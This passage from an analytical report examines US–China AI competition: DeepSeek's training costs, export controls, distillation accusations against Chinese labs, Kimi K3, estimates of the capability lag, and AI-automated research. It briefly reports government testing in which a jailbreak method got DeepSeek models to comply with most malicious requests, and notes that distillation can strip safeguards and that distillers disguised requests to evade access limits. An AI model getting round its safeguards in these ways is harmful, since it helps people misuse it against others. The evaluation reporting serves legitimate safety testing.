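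| 8-bit training | Methods with few successful tests in large-scale pretraining | By its own account, the first proof that it works on an extremely large model | Saves computation, and one fix corrects a weakness found on the H800 |
| DualPipe and limited routing | Earlier schedules for dividing work among chips | A schedule that hides most communication | Answers the slow links directly, though DualPipe also helps with lighter traffic |
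| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI's o1 had shown the results but not the method | A published recipe, using a group comparison that DeepSeek had described in 2024 | Needs little compute compared with pretraining |

Mixture-of-experts designs were already well known, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek's larger achievement was making all these techniques work together in one very large training run.

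### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, argued that V3 was about as cheap as one should have expected. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling fourfold a year. He also thought V3 was worse than the best American models by an amount equivalent to a factor of two in cost. The expected saving is then

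saving = 4^t × 2

where t is the time between the models in years. A model trained a year after its American counterparts should therefore cost an eighth as much.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says V3 performed close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. For that gap, the formula predicts that costs would fall by a factor of 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 would be on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $25 million to $35 million. If costs were falling only threefold a year, the range would be $21 million to $28 million. Both ranges fit "a few tens of millions." Even if Sonnet had cost $50 million, V3 would have been at most about 2.4 times cheaper than the trend predicted.

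Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had campaigned for stricter export controls, and the factor of two is only a judgment. Still, his main conclusion is sound, because no plausible numbers put V3 far ahead of the trend. The new development, as he acknowledged, was that the first company to show the expected fall in cost was Chinese.

Amodei thought R1 was less innovative than V3. He argued that developers had only begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a small amount of spending brought large gains, and that several companies could build such a model if they started from a strong one. R1's $294,000 cost supports this. But a commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* noted that the team behind the ARC-AGI test considered R1-Zero more important than R1, and asked whether Amodei was playing it down.

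### Whether V3 shows that export controls failed

People who think compute most warrants protection reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which it could buy legally for a year. The government didn't ban the H800 until October 2023, although Gregory Allen, an expert on export controls, told Congress that former officials said it had recognized the problem by December 2022. Nvidia's sales to China in the year before the ban exceeded $9 billion. The H100 was never legal there, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, though Nvidia described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with the controls.

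In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, then at RAND, added that controls affect a country's supply of chips over many years and don't immediately stop anyone from training a model. DeepSeek had also reportedly bought A100s before the controls began. V3 is therefore evidence that the first controls were badly designed, but we can learn little from it about what strict ones can do.

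Liang's comments support the case for compute. He said in the 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Amodei, however, claimed that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies, guessing that its 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. Both men could be right if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but not for the larger models it wanted to build next.

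Critics of the controls draw the opposite lesson. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's work on slow data links is an example. But most of its techniques save compute on any chip, and American companies with plenty of chips look for similar savings. Liang said the memory-saving method began with a young researcher who had studied how attention designs were evolving and wanted to try an alternative. Scarcity probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, but nothing in the case shows that it sped up the company's research overall.

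The better argument against relying on chip controls is that the final run took only 2,048 chips, few enough for a smuggler to supply. Huawei's Horinger data center could complete V3's training in about a day and a half if its chips ran as well as H800s. No realistic export control can stop a large country from building such a model once others have shown how. Amodei accepted this and argued that the controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, which are much harder to hide.

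If Josephson is right that V3's most valuable methods work best at large scale, the compute used in its final run also understates how much its methods needed. Josephson bases this view of V3 mainly on published work. Josephson's own experiments used a model with only 165 million weights and did not include a mixture of experts.

### The value of secrets to a company that publishes

DeepSeek's results support the claim that methods are valuable. Liang estimated in July 2024 that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Half of the handicap came from worse model designs and training, and half from less efficient use of data:

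2 × 2 = 4

At that rate, 10,000 chips in China would do the work of 2,500 in a leading foreign lab. Better methods could therefore make up for a large shortage of chips. Judging by V3, DeepSeek seems to have closed much of this efficiency gap within half a year.

However, DeepSeek then published its methods. Liang said that the company lost nothing by publishing, that it helped attract researchers, and that closed development gives only a temporary advantage. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the training setup from DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models, and other Chinese labs have adopted DeepSeek's designs. Amodei expected American companies to use any of DeepSeek's efficiency gains they hadn't already found to train better models for the same money. As in the two-effect model, a method that everyone adopts doesn't reduce the leader's advantage in chips.

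OpenAI's o1 is a better test of secrecy. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 without publishing the training method or showing users the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 matched it about four months later. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute. Secrecy gained OpenAI little, partly because anyone who used o1 could see that longer reasoning worked. American companies allege that DeepSeek trained on their models' outputs. If it did, R1 is weaker evidence that DeepSeek discovered the method independently.

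R1 does not show that all secrets are worth so little. Outsiders can't tell how long a method with no visible effects would stay secret, and the companies that use such methods don't announce them. Heim still regarded leaks as a serious threat to export controls. He complained that American companies had "the worst of both worlds," hiding their research from other scientists without securing it against spies.

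### The people and the weights

DeepSeek's staff are good evidence that people matter, but they offer little support for the idea that the United States can keep talent from China. Liang called the team, with its accumulated know-how and culture, the company's real protection against competitors. He also said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad and that most of its members were recent graduates or doctoral students, which fits the Hoover study's findings.

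The talent argument depends on such teams being hard to replace. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider, commenting on the interview, thought AI differed from chipmaking because a bright person in their twenties can contribute at the frontier without decades of experience. If so, China can train more researchers fairly quickly, and denying it experienced ones will achieve less. According to an unconfirmed recording, translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang told investors in 2026 that shortages of AI talent pass within two or three years.

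But people discuss DeepSeek because it succeeded. The 2024 interviewer counted seven Chinese startups building large models, and DeepSeek was the one that surprised Silicon Valley. Its success shows that China can produce such a team at home, but not that any group of able graduates would have done as well, or that China could quickly replace the team if it broke up.

The case also weakens one argument for putting weights first. DeepSeek built a model close to the frontier without stolen weights, so a capable rival can do without them. But if V3 was 7 to 10 months behind, a copy of the best American model would still have saved the company most of that time.

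DeepSeek has no weights to guard, at least for the models it releases. It published the weights of V3 and R1, and it released a later model, V4.1 Flash, under a license that lets anyone use and modify it.

### Later models and the size of the gap

DeepSeek's low costs did not remain an advantage for long. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). One American model cost 35 percent less on average to reach similar performance. The best American model also beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 19 tests, and it solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

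DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse. When CAISI's testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and the department's head used the results to declare that American AI "dominates." That political interest is a reason to treat the results with caution, though some of the tests were private and DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for them.

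By April 2026 DeepSeek had regained its cost advantage but still trailed in capability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested and about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own tests had put it level with American models only two months old. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

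The difference came mostly from which tests each side used. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but only 44 percent on a private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI combines the results on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so the ratio of their odds is

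3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in what a model can do.

Amodei's estimate of V3's lag was similar, at 7 to 10 months. The two estimates use different methods, so comparing them can't show a small change, but they give no sign that DeepSeek was about to overtake the leaders or that tighter chip controls had left it far behind. To stay eight months behind, DeepSeek had to improve about as fast as the American companies.

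A shortage of labeled data, as well as chips, may be holding DeepSeek back. In the unconfirmed recording, Liang says the company's gap in post-training is mainly due to a lack of high-quality labeled data, and that half of its core researchers are labeling it. He says the bottleneck is time, not money or chips. If the recording is genuine, one of DeepSeek's main shortages in 2026 was data, which most lists of protected assets leave out.

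### Running V4.1 Flash on Huawei chips

DeepSeek has also begun to depend less on American hardware. On December 1, 2026, it released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the company said Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial amount of user traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The model typically began to answer after 0.28 seconds and produced about 138 tokens a second for each user.

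These speeds are good, but the system had already processed and stored most of the input, so the first figure is better than it would be for new text. DeepSeek also didn't disclose how many Ascend chips it uses or what share of its traffic they handle. The statement is about running a finished model, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek can train its best models on Huawei chips. The released software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

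*DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (凤凰网, 2026) cites a person close to DeepSeek who said that working with Ascend and other domestic chips was one of the company's priorities for the year. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the partnership as an exchange between DeepSeek, which can't buy the compute it needs, and Huawei, which has no frontier lab of its own to prove that its chips work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

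DeepSeek's engineers are improving the software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and other Chinese companies can copy their work for free. This is the strongest support so far for the objection that export controls help Huawei. But Huawei's manufacturing bottlenecks remain, so although DeepSeek will get more out of each chip, it will still have to compete with other Chinese companies for a small supply.

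## Copying through model outputs and the speed of fast followers

American AI companies accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of saving compute through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American models. A developer can distill a model without stealing its weights or code or hiring anyone who built it, so protecting chips, weights, insights and talent does little to stop distillation.

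### How distillation works

A student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. The student usually has some ability already, because its developer has pretrained it or started from an open-weight model. The developer writes questions that require the skill it wants the student to learn, collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest.

In the original version of the method, the developer can see the probability q that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student's own probabilities p to reduce

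loss = −Σ q × ln(p)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. From this one example, the student learns that the second token is a reasonable choice and twice as likely as the third. Someone who uses a closed model over the internet normally sees only the text. The loss is then −ln(p) for the token the teacher chose, as in pretraining, and the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

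DeepSeek tested distillation by training an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's own R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The same Alibaba model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek instead gave it a long run of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, but outsiders learn less from a model whose developer hides the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

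Distillation should work best for skills visible in an answer, such as the steps of a proof or the structure of good code, and poorly for subjects the questions never cover or the teacher refuses to discuss. The student's developer also doesn't learn how the teacher's developer achieved these results or which experiments failed, so distillation is less useful for building something better than the teacher. However, a student can sometimes outperform its teacher, as AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

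A distilled model doesn't necessarily inherit the original's safeguards. In an April 2026 memo, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation lets foreign developers strip out security protections. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he also said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less.

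### Why the four protections do not stop it

Chip controls are meant to slow a rival's research, but a rival that distills can skip some of the experiments the leader ran to learn how to get good answers. The rival still needs chips to pretrain the student and to run it, so FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, goes too far when it describes distillation as a loophole that lets China avoid the controls by copying American models instead of training its own.

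Keeping a training method secret doesn't stop rivals from imitating its results. They can train a model on another model's answers without knowing how that model learned to produce them.

Security for weights also doesn't stop rivals from copying a model through its outputs. Under the output limit in the earlier example, a thief would have needed 231 days to extract the weights, but the limit would still allow about two billion tokens of text out each day, and a rival could train on any of it.

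Distillation also lets a rival get some of the benefit of the leader's talent without hiring it away. The teacher model's answers reflect the judgment of the researchers who trained it and the experts they paid to grade its work. The rival still needs good engineers to choose the questions and recognize bad answers.

To stop distillation completely, a leader would have to keep outsiders from using its best model. Anthropic came close to this with Mythos 5, which it gave to a small group of partners. Most companies can't afford to do that for long, because they fund their research partly by selling access.

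### The September 2026 advisory

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation attacks, according to Lawfare. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, collects Anthropic's figures. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody has independently verified these counts, and they cover different periods.

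The US government made its most detailed accusation on September 8, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named those four companies along with StepFun and Z.ai. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, disguising their requests to get around access limits, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

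The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they conclude from the scale and sophistication of these campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement." Scale is weak evidence for that, because ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. However, DeepSeek's test with 800,000 examples shows that a small amount of good data can make a large difference in post-training.

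The dates in the accusation against DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, according to Digital Today, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The first versions of V3 and R1 came out around the start of 2025, months before either model.

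The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated both models, and by September 2025 CAISI had evaluated a newer R1 and V3.1. DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, late enough to have been trained on outputs from GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, which doesn't fit a campaign dated to mid-2025, so the agencies made a mistake in either the dates or the list of models.

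The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. Later versions can't support that claim either, because the figure is for the first V3. Of the 12 listed models, only some of the GPT-4 family existed when DeepSeek trained that version. DeepSeek may have distilled those, but most of the list is irrelevant to the claim.

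The list for Moonshot is odd in a different way. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

#### The recommended defenses

The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another and with cloud providers. Sharing helps because a campaign spread across several companies may look ordinary to each of them.

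The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects to altering answers because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would then flag 900 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers, so about 92 percent of the people receiving altered answers would be innocent. The company could lower that share by acting only on the clearest cases, but it would then miss more distillers.

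#### The replies

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. The Chinese government responded the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" (Associated Press, *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, 2026).

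China's Commerce Ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but its reply didn't address the agencies' complaint about disguised requests.

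### Kimi K3

The agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable following the June export order. Moonshot promised to publish the weights later that month. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Moonshot described K3 as competitive with Fable 5, which was then the most advanced widely available model.

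Outside rankings mostly supported this. According to Interconnects, K3 came second on Vals AI's general index and third on Artificial Analysis's, behind only Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts it within three points of Fable 5 at a much lower cost per task. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, was impressed by the scores but found the model somewhat brittle.

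On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*). That week, Beijing rejected the accusation of theft.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who called the charge "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that if the charge were true, the company would have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

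Xian's reply is good evidence that Fable wasn't the source of most of K3's ability, since nobody could pretrain such a large model in two weeks. But a developer can add distilled data late in training. Turning V3 into R1 would have taken DeepSeek only about three days on the chips it had used for V3. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, about 640,000 exchanges a day, a developer could collect about nine million in two weeks. Fable had also been available for three days in June. The timing therefore allows for some distillation from Fable late in K3's training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

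#### The gap in hacking ability

The British and American governments' AI testing centers jointly tested K3, with the American models' safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting flaws in Chrome's software | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
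| Tasks in which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why K3 did so much worse here than on general tests. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Fable's answers would contain little about hacking. If this explanation is right, classifiers meant to prevent misuse also keep dangerous skills out of a rival's training data.

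However, DeepSeek's models were already weakest at hacking and software engineering in CAISI's 2025 tests, long before Fable existed. Chinese developers may have trained their models less for these tasks. CAISI also gives K3's overall hacking score a wide margin of error because it comes from a single set of 41 tasks.

#### Whether to ban Chinese open models

K3 restarted an argument in Washington about banning or restricting Chinese open-weight models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes one camp that wants to keep the models out of American infrastructure for security reasons and another, mostly software engineers who use them, that objects to the cost. A group speaking for smaller technology companies urged President Trump not to ban the models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American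 ones on price.

A ban would reduce Chinese developers' sales and influence in the United States, but it would do little to protect American technology. Moonshot could keep distilling from American models whether or not Americans used Kimi. Lambert adds that American defenders would lose access to models that attackers elsewhere could still use.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

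Fedasiuk thinks distillation explains less than many people in Washington believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and credits Moonshot with developing its own method for coordinating groups of AI agents. He still wants to stop fraudulent distillation, but expects this would "slow, not stop" China.

Lambert similarly thinks distillation contributed at most a small part to K3. By Moonshot's own account, changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into performance as its predecessor, Kimi K2. K3's new way of handling long texts, for example, is part of the network's structure, which Moonshot couldn't have learned from Claude's answers. But some of the efficiency gain came from better training data, which could include distilled answers.

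SCSP takes the threat more seriously than Fedasiuk does but is more cautious than the three agencies. It acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that "convergence does not establish causation." Its main evidence of convergence is Epoch AI's capability index, which combines more than 50 tests. SCSP estimates from the index that China was about 26 points behind in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025.

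Those readings don't fit well with the idea that distillation is the core of China's strategy. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024," by which time most of the narrowing had probably happened, and the gap then grew while the campaigns were under way. It might have grown even more without them, and some distillation may have started earlier. The amount of alleged copying also doesn't match the results. Anthropic attributes eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, but Moonshot built the better model. (The Moonshot count probably predates Fable, however.)

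The companies also appear to value the outputs of American models highly. SCSP cites a report that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

The disagreement matters because it determines how much lead time better defenses could preserve. Suppose distillation closes a share d of the gap that would otherwise exist. Then

lag without distillation = present lag / (1 − d)

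For a rival now six months behind, stopping all distillation would lengthen the lag to 6.7 months if the share is 10 percent, and to 12 months if it is 50 percent. Nobody has measured this share, but the public evidence suggests that distillation is more likely to be a useful supplement than the core of a national strategy.

### How far behind the followers are

The most carefully described recent measurement, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open models with closed ones on hacking tasks. Researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also ran it through simulated network attacks. For each open model, they then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

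Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, four months after Opus 4.6 came out in February. In the simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it, in November 2025. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models.

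CAISI found the eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro through the same kind of matching, using nine tests in five fields. The model came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, released the previous August.

Other estimates are less formal. In Interconnects, Lambert judged that K3 had cut the lag from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, puts it at 2–3 months but doesn't explain how the lag was measured.

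| Estimate | Comparison | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | Matched performance on tests | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Matched performance on nine tests | About 8 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Judgment from rankings and experience | 3 to 5 months |
| Graylin, 2026 | Chinese and American models | Not stated | 2 to 3 months |
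| Wang, November 2026 | Chinese and American labs | Estimate in an essay | 6 to 9 months |

Epoch's index gives a rough check on Lambert's figure. A gap in points can be turned into months by dividing it by the leader's speed:

lag = gap in points / points the leader gains per month

According to SCSP, the American frontier rose from about 142 points in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. K3 scored 158, five points below Fable 5. At that rate, the gap is about four months, in the middle of Lambert's range.

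The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Developers can prepare for well-known public tests, so a lag measured on those will look shorter than one measured on private tests. K3's results also show that a model can be close to the frontier in general ability but far from it in hacking.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a follower releases a model in June that equals the leader's model from January. The lag is five months in June, but it grows to ten months by November if the follower releases nothing else. Lambert wrote within days of K3's release, when China's lag was at its shortest. Wang's higher figure from November may therefore reflect the date as much as any change in China's underlying speed.

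Comparing open and closed models is also only roughly a way of comparing countries. The best open models are now Chinese, but a Chinese company may have a stronger model that it hasn't published. American companies also hold models back, so a lag measured from public releases leaves out whatever they are using internally.

### Other ways to catch up

Followers would still catch up if distillation stopped. The compute needed to match a demonstrated capability falls sharply each year, and at least four routes other than distillation also help followers match it.

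| Route | Example | What might slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading published research | Academics introduced Gated Delta Networks, an efficient way to handle long texts, in late 2024, and related designs were in frontier models by mid-2026 | Companies publish less, though academics and Chinese labs continue |
| Building on open weights | The American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Developers keep their weights closed |
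| Knowing that something is possible | DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in four months without a published method | The leader delays release and says nothing about its results |
| Independent discovery | Moonshot's work on groups of AI agents | The rival has fewer chips for experiments or fewer good researchers |

Published research helps both American and Chinese labs. Graylin notes that Chinese labs usually describe their methods in detailed papers, so American developers can learn from them without distilling Chinese models. American companies would gain more from this exchange if they published less, as long as Chinese labs didn't respond by doing the same.

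It is much harder to hide that something is possible, as o1 showed. A leader could keep such a result secret only by delaying the product, and the delay would have to be long enough to justify the lost sales.

Secrecy does not prevent independent discovery. Graylin says that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, which makes theft a poor explanation for most of the country's progress. Paper counts are a weak measure of frontier work, but K3's design supports the same point. Limiting chips is more relevant to independent discovery, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If American companies blocked distillation, Chinese labs would have to run more of their own experiments, so a chip shortage would hurt them more.

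### The anti-distillation bill and sanctions

Congress is considering a bill against distillation by foreign rivals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection a week after its introduction on April 15. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

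According to FDD Action, the bill would have the secretary of state assess which foreign entities of concern are extracting capabilities from closed American models. The government would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List." It could then freeze their assets or restrict American exports to them by adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two main objections to the bill. The first is that it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. The second is that it requires too little evidence before the government names a company, so the list could depend on what American AI companies choose to disclose. Critics want the law to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and they want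 the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. The errors in the September advisory make the request for evidence summaries look reasonable.

The bill had not become law by mid-November. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it and to put the accused labs on the Entity List. A newer bipartisan bill, reported on October 22, is milder. It would have NIST, the government's standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

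The administration can impose sanctions without a new law, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened them on July 21, saying that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Fedasiuk argues that existing powers are sufficient and that Washington should use them against fraud, not distillation. He thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can save a model's answers and train on them later.

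Sanctions would affect the six companies differently. MiniMax earns roughly 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, according to Graylin, so losing foreign customers and banks could cripple it. Z.ai gets more than 60 percent of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own computers. It has been on the Entity List since January 2025, for reasons unrelated to distillation, and still built GLM-5.2.

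## How automated AI research changes the ranking

If a model can do AI research, anyone with its weights and enough chips could run copies of it as researchers, and the copies would produce new insights. A rival who stole the weights would therefore gain most of what weights, insights and talent offer, and would lack only the chips. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that a company with such a model has good reason to use it only for its own research rather than sell access. A rival could then get such a model only by stealing it or building an equivalent.

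The argument has four premises:

1. Models can do most of the work of AI research, including deciding what to try.
2. This makes AI progress much faster.
3. The weights hold most of what the model needs to do the same work elsewhere.
4. The thief has enough chips to run the copies and test their ideas.

### What research agents can do in late 2026

Models now do a lot of well-defined research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern," which carries out tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants a fuller automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's estimate that agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work.

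The agents are much less reliable when working alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, they finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference.

METR's capability update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also found uneven progress. METR rates each task it gives models by how long people took to do it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none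 of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the difference. It works well when a program can check an answer immediately, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that way, and its results may take months to arrive.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) warns against extrapolating from benchmarks. It compares the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length METR's trend would predict for equally capable models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some gap is to be expected because company work is messier than a benchmark, but one this large is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on benchmarks alone.

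The first premise is therefore true of much routine work and false of research as a whole.

### How much faster research has become

The best evidence for the second premise is METR's investigation of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

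Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work out how much of the speedup comes from AI. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of it. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, where research speed rises with labor to the power 0.55, that would take about 2.6 times as much research labor. OpenAI's three extra days of work would quadruple its labor and make research 2.1 times as fast, if the agents' work were as useful as people's. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

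METR's estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clearer in data on unreleased models.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

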